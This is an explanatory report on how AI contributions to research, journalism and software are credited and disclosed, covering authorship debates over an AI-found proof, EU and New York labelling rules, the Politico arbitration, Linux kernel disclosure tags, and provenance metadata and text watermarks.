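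In Computational Complexity's *Two Erdős Problems on Points in the Plane and AI* (2026), Gasarch named three OpenAI researchers: Lijie Chen, who had used the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, who had verified the proof. He suggested in the comments that perhaps they should have been the authors. Sébastien Bubeck, also of OpenAI, replied that creating such a model takes so much work that the result was an achievement of the whole company, and that it was inappropriate to single out "humans at the end of the funnel". On his account, the name on the paper credits the model's builders at least as much as the model. The paper is therefore a poor example of naming an AI system, although people on both sides of the debate treat it as one.

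Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, took up the question there three days later in *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). He agreed with Bubeck about this paper and compared it to the one that verified the Higgs boson, which has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly three thousand names at the end. He thought that if OpenAI published its paper formally, it should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding author to handle legal matters. He would not list the mathematicians whose work was in the training data, because mathematicians cite the work they rely on rather than making its creators co-authors.

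Fortnow would treat a model as a tool only after its developer had released it to the public. A researcher who then used it to solve an open problem, even with a single prompt, should disclose its role but need not add the company as an author. This is a sensible rule for crediting engineers, since papers don't list a microscope's manufacturer as an author, but it works less well for identifying where a result originated. The same model could produce the same proof from the same prompt before and after its release, yet the author would change from OpenAI to whoever typed the prompt.

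Fortnow also proposed a thought experiment in which a professor and a student write a paper together by email, and each puts in enough work to be a co-author. The professor then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. Fortnow thought the student should be removed from the author list, but that publishing the paper as the professor's alone would feel strange.

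Listing the professor as sole author feels strange because it implies that she did all the thinking, when she did only about half. A specific disclosure would correct that impression for anyone who read it. Someone who wants AI systems named would ask why the chatbot's half deserves less prominence than it had when everyone thought it was the student's. The usual answer, that a co-author must be able to defend the work, doesn't help much here, because the student probably couldn't have defended his half either. A rule that requires authors to name AI systems also depends on whoever used them being honest about it. If the professor had submitted the paper before finding out about the chatbot, she would have named the wrong co-author in good faith.

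### Gowers and the humanity of authorship

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist and one of the nine mathematicians who commented on the unit distance proof, attended the workshop that produced the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* but has not signed it. In a July 2026 post, *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he explains that he agrees with most of it but finds it too confident in several places, including its recommendation to "affirm the humanity of authorship". He isn't sure what this means for the unit distance problem. People explained the proof very well, and the model used difficult mathematics that people had created, but nobody has credited the solution itself to a human, and he thinks nobody should.

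He imagines a future AI that reads the literature, solves the problems it finds there and has a computer check every proof. People would then have nothing left to take credit or responsibility for, and he asks whether mathematicians should therefore consider the results undesirable. Perhaps people would mind theorems without owners no more than they mind stars that are not named after astronomers.

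Harris replied in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, where he read Gowers as wanting AI to be eligible for authorship. Harris reports that the mathematician Thomas Hales declined to sign for the same reason. But Gowers makes a slightly different argument in his post, that mathematicians should care less about who owns results. If one person gets a model to solve a famous problem with a single prompt and another works out how to explain the solution to other mathematicians, Gowers would give most of the credit to the second.

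Harris would reserve authorship for an entity that intends to be an author. He argues that if a pile of blocks fell over and spelled out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the blocks would not be its author. That seems right, but the person who found them wouldn't be its author either. The example therefore supports keeping the model's name off the author line, but gives no reason to put a human name there.

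### Naming the system without making it an author

Most of the detailed proposals keep AI systems off the author line and name them elsewhere in the paper. *Credit Where Credit Is Due*, Caparelli Piochi's position paper for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, distinguishes four levels of AI contribution and assigns a form of credit to each.

| Level | What the AI does | Example | Credit |
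|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool | Carries out computations that people specify | AlphaFold predicting a protein's structure | Citation or mention in the methods section |
| 2. Assistant | Suggests or filters options, and a person decides | A language model used for brainstorming | Acknowledgment with details of the model |
| 3. Collaborator | Generates hypotheses and designs experiments, and people validate them | AI "co-scientists" | Structured statement of the AI's contribution |
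| 4. Autonomous discoverer | Does the research from start to finish and originates the core findings | Autonomous laboratories | Mandatory AI contributor section and a human accountability statement |

At the top two levels, authors would have to identify the system and state its role, how people validated its work, and its known limitations. Named people would also take responsibility for specific parts of the paper. Caparelli Piochi rejects AI authorship for the usual reason, that a model cannot be held responsible for the work. But he thinks a ban alone makes matters worse, because researchers with no proper way to credit an AI system have an incentive to obscure what it did and claim all the credit.

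His scheme would work well for the unit distance result, because the model would be named in a contributor section and identifiable people would sign the paper. He compares an AI discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize to a measurement made with a telescope, for which the prize goes to the scientists who built the instrument. The comparison is awkward for researchers who use a company's model, since it suggests that the credit belongs to the company's engineers.

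The scheme is less clear about single ideas. The biologist's chatbot counts as an assistant because it offered a suggestion and left the decision to her, but it also resembles a collaborator because it generated a hypothesis that she validated. Caparelli Piochi calls the boundary between these two levels the consequential one, and many AI-originated ideas would fall on it. An author who wanted to play down a chatbot's part could plausibly choose the lower level and write a line in the acknowledgments. *Credit Where Credit Is Due* also assumes that autonomy, intellectual contribution and opacity increase together, which is not always true. The model that solved the unit distance problem supplied the central argument without human help, yet Gasarch found the final proof readable. A chatbot with almost no autonomy can also supply a paper's thesis in one reply.

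*LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (2026) avoids some of this difficulty by working role by role. It proposes CRediT-AIR, which adds AI involvement to the CRediT roles and would have authors report how much the AI did and how autonomously it worked. The biologist would not have to choose one level for the whole project. Researchers could use the entries to study, for example, whether papers with AI help in conceptualization are more novel, or whether AI that writes software displaces human co-authors. The paper says its proposal elaborates on a suggestion from ChatGPT, which is a simple and rather good example of naming a system for an idea.

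Neither scheme removes the incentive to hide AI use. Caparelli Piochi wants funders to count building scientific AI systems as an achievement, like building experimental apparatus, but that would reward the builders and do little for the biologist.

### Papers that listed AI as an author

Scientists had listed AI systems as authors before any of these schemes existed. In *The sounds of science*, a 2019 collection, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy noted that one scientist had already done so, somewhat jokingly. He argued against the practice because a contributor should be able to benefit from being listed and to take moral responsibility for the work's shortcomings. He still wanted papers to acknowledge AI, because readers might otherwise misunderstand how the authors had obtained and verified their results.

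Within weeks of its release in November 2022, ChatGPT was listed as an author of a preprint about medical licensing exams, an editorial on nursing education and an article about the drug rapamycin. A journal later published the exam study without ChatGPT as an author, and the nursing journal removed ChatGPT from the editorial's byline in a correction. Publishers soon began banning AI authors.

Agents4Science, a conference organised by researchers at Stanford University and the company Together AI, reversed the usual rule in October 2025 by requiring an AI system to be the first author of every paper. The AI had to contribute substantially to planning, carrying out and writing up the research, and people could be co-authors. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that they wanted to study AI's abilities in the open,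 since journals prohibited AI co-authors and researchers often hid their use of AI. Some people took part for other reasons. *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (2025) describes an automated research system whose developers submitted a paper to get feedback from the conference's AI reviewers.

The organisers received 315 submissions and rejected 62 as incomplete. Three language models reviewed the remaining 253, human experts read the 79 with the highest scores, and the programme committee accepted 48. Authors had to complete a checklist stating whether each stage of the research was at least 95 percent human, mostly human, mostly AI, or at least 95 percent AI. The four stages were developing the hypothesis, designing and implementing the experiments, analysing the results, and writing.

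Authors reported that AI had done at least 95 percent of the work at every stage in 23.3 percent of the complete submissions and 14.9 percent of the accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement, but the evidence is weak. The 14.9 percent represents about seven papers, and the share in which AI did most of the work at every stage was almost the same among submissions (56.7 percent) and accepted papers (55.3 percent).

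The checklists also showed that people contributed more to hypotheses and experimental design than to analysis and writing. Some authors complained that their models struggled to come up with new or complex experiments beyond the templates they were given. Authors estimated the contributions themselves, but at a conference for AI-led research they had more reason to exaggerate the AI's share than to understate it, so the finding about hypotheses is fairly believable for 2025. It may not hold for the models of late 2026, one of which supplied the main ideas of the spanning tree paper.

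Readers could learn much less from the author lists than from the checklists. All 48 accepted papers had an AI first author because the rules required it, including papers for which people had done most of the work at one or more stages. To find out where a hypothesis came from, a reader had to look at the checklist. First authorship also didn't make the AI systems more accountable. Only 111 of the 253 submissions passed an automated check with no suspect references, and the organisers concluded that human co-authors had to check references carefully.

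### Who gains and who answers

The most common objection to naming AI systems is that it separates credit from liability. A drafter of the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* told Harris that it was "very clever and extremely political" of OpenAI's staff to take all the responsibility and none of the credit. Harris compares holding an AI responsible to blaming the tank that leaked poisonous gas at Bhopal, which nobody suggested in the decades of court cases that followed. The comparison is fair, but OpenAI did not ask anyone to hold Astra responsible.

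A reader of Silicon Reckoner proposed a compromise in which an AI system could be a co-author without bearing any responsibility. Under ACM's rules, for example, the people who signed would be responsible for the AI's part anyway, so there would be no gap in liability as long as at least one person signed. But the compromise would cause confusion, because editors, universities and databases treat everyone on an author list as responsible and would have to start distinguishing the AI systems from the people. Listing AI contributors separately seems better, because it gives readers the same information about origin without that problem.

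Computer-checked proofs make it easier to accept responsibility for correctness, but authors must also answer for other things, such as their use of earlier work. According to Scientific American, a key step in one of OpenAI's ten results combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

Naming a commercial model also advertises it. In Silicon Reckoner's *About that Erdős problem*, Harris pointed out that the unit distance announcement came while OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some readers of Computational Complexity called the author line deceptive marketing. An ICML 2026 workshop's *AI Scientists* programme says the field lacks the shared definitions needed to distinguish marketing from true milestones.

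A company's attribution can be true even when the company has a commercial interest in it, and the nine outside mathematicians accepted that the model had produced the proof. But they had to rely largely on OpenAI for how the model came to produce it. OpenAI had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems and announced the one it solved. A researcher using a public model has an interest in hiding the model's part, because that makes her look more original. A rule that AI systems must be named therefore corrects false claims of human originality, but it also makes it more rewarding for companies to exaggerate what their models did. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) warns that credit and money could become unfairly concentrated if nobody separates human from AI contributions. It proposes software that would trace who and what contributed to a discovery and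 divide any income accordingly.

Company authorship also hides individuals, and later papers repeat the problem. *Algorithmic exploration of the unit distance problem in the rational plane* (2026), for example, cites the proof under "OpenAI", so readers learn neither which model found it nor whom to ask about it. Bubeck may be right that hundreds of people deserve credit, but physicists dealt with the same problem decades ago by writing rules. In 1988 the team building a detector at Stanford's linear accelerator decided that all its physicists would be authors of its physics papers, and that the engineers would also be authors of the first. A 1994 policy at Fermilab, another American physics laboratory, required authors to work on the experiment for twelve hours a week. OpenAI could adopt a similar rule, and it would have to name people anyway to publish in an ACM journal.

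Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, named both himself and the AI system Claude when he announced his proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, so anyone with a question about the proof knows whom to ask. He wrote that he had discovered it "working with Claude", as reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026). He also described his own part in guiding the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026).

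## The view that an accountable editor can stand in for a label

When a newspaper prints something false, readers complain to the newspaper, whether the mistake began with a reporter, a press release or a chatbot. One could argue that a label about AI adds nothing useful if an identifiable editor has checked the text and answers for it. The European Union has written a version of this argument into law. Since 2 August 2026, its publishers have had to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless someone has reviewed the text and holds editorial responsibility for it. Editorial responsibility is a publisher's or editor's legal or professional duty for what is published.

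### Why an editor might be enough

Newspapers have never told readers much about how they make their articles. A columnist may use a research assistant, a transcription program and a spellchecker, and her editor may rewrite her opening paragraph, all without notice to readers. Readers rely on the publisher, which chooses what to print, has to correct its mistakes, and can be sued if a false claim damages someone's reputation. The Economist prints almost everything unsigned on this basis. An editor is as much at fault for accepting a bad paragraph from a chatbot as for accepting one from an intern.

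A label also leaves readers to check the text themselves, which editors do better. Someone who learns that AI wrote an article about a city budget may read it more warily, but she probably doesn't have a copy of the budget or the time to check the figures. An editor can check them before publication, but the label doesn't show whether one did. The code of practice on AI-generated content that the European Commission (2026) published in June defines the purpose of labels as informing people of a text's artificial origin, and expressly excludes informing them about its trustworthiness.

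Another argument for this view is that it gives publishers an incentive to check AI-written articles. If a proper check by an editor removes the need for a label, a publisher who expects labels to put readers off has a reason to pay for the check. That reason disappears if every AI-written article needs a label however carefully an editor has checked it.

These arguments are strongest when AI supplies only the wording. Suppose a reporter attends a council meeting, has a chatbot turn her notes into an article, and sends both to her editor, who checks the article against the notes line by line. Readers seem to lose nothing by not knowing that the chatbot wrote the sentences.

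### What Article 50(4) requires

Article 50 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, deals with transparency. Its fourth paragraph applies to deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system in their work. For a news article, the deployer is usually the publisher or the writer, rather than the company that built the model. Deployers must disclose deepfakes, meaning images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered and that could pass for real, and an editor's approval does not release them from this duty. The rule for text is more lenient. Under guidelines that the European Commission (2026) issued in July, a text needs a label only if it meets all of these conditions:

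1. An AI system generated or manipulated the text.
2. The text is published, so that a fairly large and open-ended group of people can read it, with or without paying. Private letters, internal company documents and messages to a small closed group do not count.
3. Its purpose is to inform the public by communicating knowledge, opinions or facts.
4. It concerns a matter of public interest. This includes politics, public services, health and consumer safety, as well as any economic, scientific or cultural development that people might debate.
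5. No exemption applies. One exemption covers uses of AI that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The other covers text that has undergone human review or editorial control and for which a person or company holds editorial responsibility.

The rule covers opinion, so it applies to columns and editorials as well as news reports. A newspaper would have to label an unreviewed AI summary of its own report on a town council's decision, and a lifestyle website would have to label an unreviewed article on diets and disease that AI had partly rewritten. A fantasy novel needs no label, and neither does a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user. When a label is required, readers must be able to see it without special software when they first encounter the text, so a machine-readable mark in the file is not enough.

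The columnist who took her argument about free buses from a chatbot would not meet the first condition for a label, because she wrote every sentence herself and Article 50(4) covers text worded by AI, not ideas that came from it. She would not have to label the column even if she published it on her own website without an editor.

The duty to label text is already in force. When EU lawmakers amended the AI Act this year, they gave developers of existing systems until 2 December to add machine-readable marks, but they did not postpone the labelling duty. It covers text published on or after 2 August, even if AI generated it earlier. Publishers can leave older articles unlabelled. A company that breaches the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. Anyone who believes a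 publisher has broken the rule can complain to the national authority.

### What counts as a review

The editorial exemption takes up less than a sentence of the AI Act, and a lenient reading would have made it nearly worthless to readers. The European Commission interprets it more strictly in its guidelines. Human review requires people with relevant knowledge to deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check its facts. Editorial control requires a responsible editor to have and use the authority to approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, including the accuracy of its claims and the trustworthiness of its sources.

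A spelling check does not qualify a publisher for the exemption from labelling, nor does a quick approval by an editor who has not engaged with the content. A publisher also can't rely on having an editorial policy or on having a second AI system review the first one's work. If AI makes a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies. A newspaper can print an AI-generated summary without a label if its editor-in-chief has exercised proper control over it, and a research centre can do the same with a blog post that has passed internal peer review.

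The guidelines do not set a minimum time or number of staff for approval. On a website that publishes hundreds of AI summaries a day, it will be hard to tell when approval becomes cursory.

Someone must also hold ultimate legal responsibility for publication, and under the guidelines the publisher should make that person's or company's identity and contact details easy to find. The publisher may put these details in the website's terms and conditions. Yet the same guidelines treat an AI label as inadequate if it appears only in the terms of use, because people often do not read them. Readers may therefore miss the name that makes the label unnecessary. This hardly matters for a well-known newspaper, whose readers know whom to contact, but it does matter for an obscure website about health or politics.

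Munch (2026), in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, reports that independent experts drew up the code of practice. Signing is voluntary for publishers. Under the European Commission's final text, media companies that already work under recognised editorial standards can claim the exemption by following their existing procedures. Other signatories must have a policy that names whoever is responsible and describes the staff and procedures they use for review, but they do not have to document their review of individual texts.

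An earlier draft would have required publishers relying on the exemption to record the date of approval and a reference to the final version of the content, according to *Innspill fra SJF og NJ om redaksjonell uavhengighet i KI forordningen* (2026), a submission on editorial independence from the Norwegian journalists' union, Norsk Journalistlag. There are good reasons not to require such records, since they would burden small newsrooms and a government could use the power to demand them against a newspaper it dislikes. But without them, an authority investigating an article six months later may find only a general policy and an editor who says she followed it.

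Because of the exemption, readers also cannot tell whether a person wrote an unlabelled article, AI wrote it and an editor checked it, or AI wrote it and the publisher ignored the law. A label comes to mean that AI wrote the text and nobody checked it properly. That is useful to know, but it concerns reliability, which labels are not meant to indicate under the code. A careful newspaper that voluntarily labels its reviewed AI text risks making readers think it skipped the review.

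### New York's FAIR News Act

New York's legislature has taken nearly the opposite approach. In June 2026 it passed the New York Fundamental Artificial Intelligence Requirements in News Act, or FAIR News Act, by what Calvert (2026), in *Constitutional Complications with Compelling Journalists to Disclose GenAI Use*, calls an overwhelming margin. On 4 November the bill was still awaiting a decision by Governor Kathy Hochul, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement by NYPIRG, a public interest group that urged her to approve it. She has until 31 December to sign or veto the bill, and it would take effect 60 days after she signed it.

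The New York State Senate's *New York fundamental artificial intelligence requirements in (FAIR) news act* (2025) would require a conspicuous notice on any news content that was "substantially composed, authored, or otherwise created" with generative AI. The notice would go at the top of the page or at the start of an audio recording. The bill covers newspapers, websites, newsletters, podcasts and broadcasters, and extends to weather, sport and entertainment. It applies to anything accessible in New York, which includes most of what news organisations put online. The attorney general could seek a court order against further violations and a penalty of $1,000 for the first offence and $5,000 for each later one.

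Under New York's proposed FAIR News Act, an editor's review would not remove the duty to label. *Senate Bill S8451B* (New York State Senate, 2025) shows that the first version of the bill, from July 2025, had a section on oversight of AI systems. Earlier versions also included protections for journalists' sources and jobs, according to *New York's FAIR News Act Would Legislate AI Guidelines for Journalists* (Ethics and Journalism Initiative, 2026). Legislators removed all of these provisions and kept the labelling requirement. The EU lets publishers choose between reviewing a text and labelling it, whereas New York would require the label and make review optional.

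The bill exempts content that is eligible for copyright registration. American copyright law protects only what a human author has created, so the exemption is a rough test of how much a person contributed to the text. An editor who checked an AI draft and printed it unchanged would not count as its author, though she probably would if she rewrote most of it. Reordering the paragraphs might give her a copyright in the arrangement but not in the sentences, and the bill does not explain whether that is enough for the exemption. If it is, many publishers could avoid the label with light editing.

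Copyright also protects only the expression of an idea, not the idea itself. The column about free buses would qualify for registration because the columnist wrote the words, so New York wouldn't require a label either. The two laws would probably apply to a few typical cases as follows.

| Text | EU, Article 50(4) | New York, if Hochul signs |
|---|---|---|
| AI summary of a political debate that nobody edits | Label | Label |
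| AI-drafted editorial; an editor corrects only the spelling | Label | Label |
| AI-drafted editorial; an editor checks the facts and argument but changes nothing | No label | Label |
| AI-drafted editorial; an editor checks it and rewrites most of it | No label | Probably no label, because of the copyright exemption |
| AI-drafted op-ed by an outside writer who does not mention the AI; an editor checks its substance | No label | Label, though the editor may not know one is necessary |
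| Column that a person writes around a chatbot's argument | No label | No label |

The outside writer's op-ed shows a weakness in each law. Article 50(4) does not require the editor to know that AI was involved, so a newspaper can qualify for the exemption by accident. New York would require a label on the same op-ed, but the newspaper could comply only if the writer told the truth about using AI or someone recognised the text as AI-written.

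Critics of the New York bill object mainly to its wording and its effect on press freedom. Hilke Schellmann, who teaches journalism at New York University, told the Ethics and Journalism Initiative that nobody can tell what "substantially" means in daily news work, or whether using AI for research would count. Gabe Rottman of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objected that requiring journalists to disclose their use of one technology but not others forces them to take a position in a public controversy. He also feared that officials would use court orders to censor outlets they disliked. The R Street Institute's *A Misguided Mandate to Regulate AI in the Newsroom* (2026) adds that the bill would burden the smallest outlets most.

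The complaint about vagueness is fair, though European publishers have similar trouble deciding what counts as a substantive review. Rottman's concern about censorship is more serious, and it applies to any law that lets officials investigate how an article was made. The EU's exemption reduces that risk by letting media companies rely on their own procedures, but this makes compliance harder to verify.

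The bill also has a purpose that an editor's review would not serve. Besides errors and plagiarism, its findings refer to a "strong interest in the preservation of human news work." Requiring a label even on work that an editor has carefully reviewed makes sense if legislators want to discourage publishers from replacing journalists, but less sense if they only want readers to get accurate news.

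In December 2025 Hochul signed a law requiring advertisers to label AI-generated performers. But on 20 November 2026 she vetoed a bill that would have required AI platforms to warn users about possible inaccuracies, as Campbell (2026) reported in *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*. Hochul called the bill inflexible and warned of "constitutional and pragmatic challenges". It had passed almost unanimously, so the FAIR News Act's large majority offers little protection against a veto. However, the FAIR News Act covers only news media, whereas the vetoed bill covered all AI output, including fiction.

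### The arbitration at Politico

Most newsrooms regulate AI through their own guidelines. Reuters, the Canadian broadcaster CBC and The Guardian had published theirs by the summer of 2023, and many others have followed. But the Ethics and Journalism Initiative found few standards that applied across the industry. Jon Schleuss, president of the NewsGuild, an American journalists' union that supports the FAIR News Act, pointed out that publishers can change their guidelines whenever they like and that nobody can enforce them.

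Journalists at the political news site Politico had stronger protection in their first union contract, which they ratified in 2024. It required the company to give 60 days' notice and negotiate before introducing AI tools that would materially affect their work. Any AI used for newsgathering also had to meet Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight. The union filed its first grievances over two AI products in August 2024, and an arbitrator ruled in its favour on 26 November 2025. The details of the ruling below come mainly from the union, which had an interest in the outcome.

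One product, Live Summaries, covered the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate live. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the arbitrator found that Politico had posted the summaries prominently on its homepage without human editing. They contained factual errors and left out context, and Politico did not correct them. The other product, Report-Builder, generated 500-word policy reports for subscribers without editorial review, and the arbitrator found "glaring errors" in these too. Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, a commentary hostile to the company, quotes him calling some of the material "erroneous and even absurd".

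He concluded that Politico had broken the contract by failing to provide notice, negotiation and human oversight. The two sides then negotiated a remedy for months, and in 2026 the company agreed to shut down Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*.

Readers of Live Summaries already had much of what the argument for editorial responsibility promises them. They knew who the publisher was and could complain to it, and it had ethical standards and experienced editors. But this did not ensure that anyone read the summaries before they went online. A union had to enforce its contract to establish that someone should have reviewed them. The ruling came about fifteen months after the first grievances, when readers no longer needed a summary of the debate.

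The reports carried Politico's brand and cited its journalists' bylined articles, so a subscriber who found a misreading of one of those articles could easily have blamed the reporter, who had no part in writing the report and no chance to correct it. Neither Article 50(4) nor the FAIR News Act regulates bylines, so a publisher who complied with either could still put a journalist's name on a text that AI had drafted. If the journalist had checked the text and agreed to answer for it, the byline would correctly identify who was accountable, but it would also credit her with writing she had not done.

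Under the EU's rules, Live Summaries would have needed a label, because the coverage concerned politics and nobody had reviewed it. It is less clear whether Report-Builder would have needed one. If only the subscriber who requested a report could see it, the report might count as unpublished, like a chatbot's answer to a single user. Publishers who offer personalised AI reports could then avoid both the label and the review, even on important subjects such as government policy.

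### What an editor can't tell readers

An editor who reviewed the column about free buses could check the agency's figures, ask whether ridership had fallen in cities that abolished fares, and make the columnist address the best counterargument. The editor's questions could also reveal what the chatbot had left out, such as a proposal to pay for the buses from a different tax. The objection that editors can only check facts therefore underestimates them, because a good opinion editor also tests the reasoning and can reject a column that is accurate but misleading.

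But the editor might not know that a chatbot had supplied the column's argument, and even if she did, readers would not learn it from the published column. STAT's editors were accountable for the physician's op-ed on drug company sales representatives and could retract it, but until they did, readers could not take into account that drug companies had paid him.

Someone who knows a lot about buses and has time to read the agency's budget can judge the argument without knowing its source. But most readers of an opinion page rely partly on who is making the argument and on how many other people have reached the same conclusion. If the columnist is known for her independent judgment, some readers will find the argument more convincing because they think it is hers.

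A newspaper can be legally liable for a false statement that damages someone, but not for a one-sided choice of question or for borrowing an argument without saying so. Editorial responsibility therefore gives publishers a much stronger reason to remove libels than to ask where an argument came from.

A popular chatbot also differs from ordinary newsroom tools because it can suggest the same argument to thousands of writers. A spellchecker does not suggest what a columnist should argue, and a research assistant who does usually works for one columnist or one newspaper. News agencies are a better comparison. Many newspapers print the same Associated Press report and credit the agency, although each paper is responsible for what it prints. Readers can see from the credit that the same story in forty newspapers may be the work of one reporter.

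Columnists don't credit a chatbot for an argument it gave them, and because each columnist rewords the argument, readers can't recognise it by comparing the columns. Each editor could do her job perfectly and still miss it, since she sees only the columns submitted to her.

Opinion editors could deal with part of this without a law. They could ask every contributor, on staff or not, whether an AI system suggested the central argument, and print the answer in a sentence under the column. Readers have seen such notes before, as on the retired teacher's op-ed in STAT. A specific sentence would be clearer than the EU's label, which readers may take as a sign that nobody checked the text. The editor would still have to trust the contributor's memory and honesty, and could check the answer only if the contributor had kept the conversation with the chatbot.

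## The view that origin should be recorded as the work is done

If an opinion editor asks a columnist in March where her argument came from, she has to remember a conversation from January and be willing to talk about it. A provenance record made during that conversation depends much less on her memory and willingness, and others can read it and disagree with her about who contributed what. Honest people need this check too, since participants in Kim and colleagues' study had little reason to lie and still revised their estimates when they saw their own logs analysed.

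Industrial laboratories worked this way long before AI. Until 2013 American patent law favoured the first person to invent something over the first to apply for a patent, so chemists wrote up their ideas in bound notebooks and had colleagues sign and date the pages. A chemist often made the entry before anyone knew whether the idea was worth money, which left her little reason to exaggerate her part in it. A chat log has the same advantage and is recorded automatically. Readers can also judge from the log how much the AI helped, so the author doesn't have to decide how much of that help is worth mentioning.

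### Tags on changes to software

This view had a large public trial in 2026 in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most web servers and Android phones. The project records each change to its code as a commit, with a message explaining it, in a history that anyone can search. In 2025 the maintainers, the senior developers who decide which changes to accept, agreed that a person must answer for every change and that contributors should disclose their tools, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). The written rule came out with Linux 7.0.

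Under the Linux kernel's rule, contributors who had help from AI added an "Assisted-by" line naming the tool and model version. A separate "Signed-off-by" line named the person who certified the code's legal status and took full responsibility for it. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* still forbids AI agents to sign off on anything. A commit could therefore show what helped produce the code separately from who was accountable for it, which a byline can't do.

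In July Jeff Layton, a kernel developer, proposed abolishing the "Assisted-by" tag because many contributors left it out, it gave AI companies free advertising, and nobody had made clear what the information was for. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, circulated a compromise that replaced the model's name with "LLM" (large language model). He mentioned that at least one maintainer was deleting the tags before accepting patches (proposed changes). The kernel project adopted the compromise in August.

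Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, defended the tag on the Linux kernel mailing list. He wanted to know when AI had helped with a patch so that he could review it accordingly, and said that if contributors lied about it, "that's on them". Others on the list used the information to decide how to review a patch and how soon. But nobody had settled how much help required a tag. One participant asked whether it was meant for a patch generated from a single prompt, for one whose author had carefully reviewed the model's work, or for both.

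On 8 October the maintainers met in Prague and decided to drop the tag, as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) reported. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for the original policy, wrote the proposal. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports his figure that about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in the test versions of Linux 7.3 had the tag. Many contributors did not know about the rule, and others deliberately ignored it. Nobody knows the true share of AI-assisted commits, but Jakub Kicinski, who helps run the kernel's networking code, estimated in a note in the Linux kernel documentation log that a third to a half of new networking patches seemed to be low-priority, AI-driven fixes and tidying. This was one maintainer's impression of one part of the kernel, but it suggests that the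 tags missed a lot of AI use. Even Kroah-Hartman came to support removing them, and by early November they were no longer in the rules.

But Slashdot's headline goes too far, because Levin's proposal did not change the Linux kernel's *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*. The guidelines ask contributors to disclose which tools they used and which parts of the change the tools affected. They suggest including short prompts in full and summarising longer sessions. According to the Linux news site LWN, quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), the maintainers now want such information in the cover letter, the message that introduces a set of patches to reviewers, instead of the permanent history. LPAR, a blog hostile to the decision, objects that when serious defects turn up later, it will be hard to find out whether AI wrote the faulty code.

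That objection is sound. A cover letter is enough for a reviewer, who needs to know about AI use once, before the patch goes in. But someone who wants to count AI's contributions, or trace a fault two years later, needs a record attached to the code itself.

A tag that a contributor types is also a disclosure, only made earlier. It depends less on memory than a note in a finished paper, but just as much on honesty. In the discussion of Corbet's patch, the developer Konstantin Ryabitsev pointed out that an AI agent can easily learn to add the tag itself and list what it did, such as "design, codegen, tests". This would show whether AI had the idea for a change or only wrote the code. In the October debate, Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, ridiculed restrictions on AI tools. That month he also posted a patch whose implementation and tests Anthropic's Claude Code had written under his direction.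 With Ryabitsev's tag, he could have listed the code and tests but not the design.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

Software can also attach a record automatically. C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, does this for images, video and other files. A camera, editing program or image generator that follows the standard adds a manifest listing what the software did, for example that a generator created a picture and someone later cropped it. The manifest also contains a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. The software signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key, and anyone with a checking tool can verify whose key signed it and whether the file has changed since.

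A screenshot has no manifest, many websites strip metadata from uploads, and copying a paragraph from a signed document does not copy the signature. A valid signature also proves only who vouched for the manifest. If a newspaper signed the column about free buses and named the columnist as its writer, the signature would be valid and the byline true, but readers would not know that a chatbot had supplied the argument.

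A statistical watermark is part of the wording, so it survives copying. In one common design, the model's software uses a secret key to divide its vocabulary into "green" and "red" words before choosing each word, and makes green words slightly more likely. The division changes from word to word, so a reader notices nothing. Someone with the key can count the green words and compare the total with what chance would produce:

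z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words, g is how many of them are green, and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green when each word is chosen. If half the vocabulary is green, a person who doesn't know the key would use about 100 green words in a 200-word text, give or take 7. If the text had 140 green words, z would be about 5.7, which would happen by chance roughly once in a hundred million texts.

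The watermark test needs a reasonably long text and a model that had some choice of words, so it works poorly on a headline or a list of dates. Paraphrasing or translating the text weakens the watermark and can remove it. People who run an open model on their own computers can turn watermarking off. Outsiders also generally depend on the developer for the key or a detector, which gives the company control over whether they can measure its influence.

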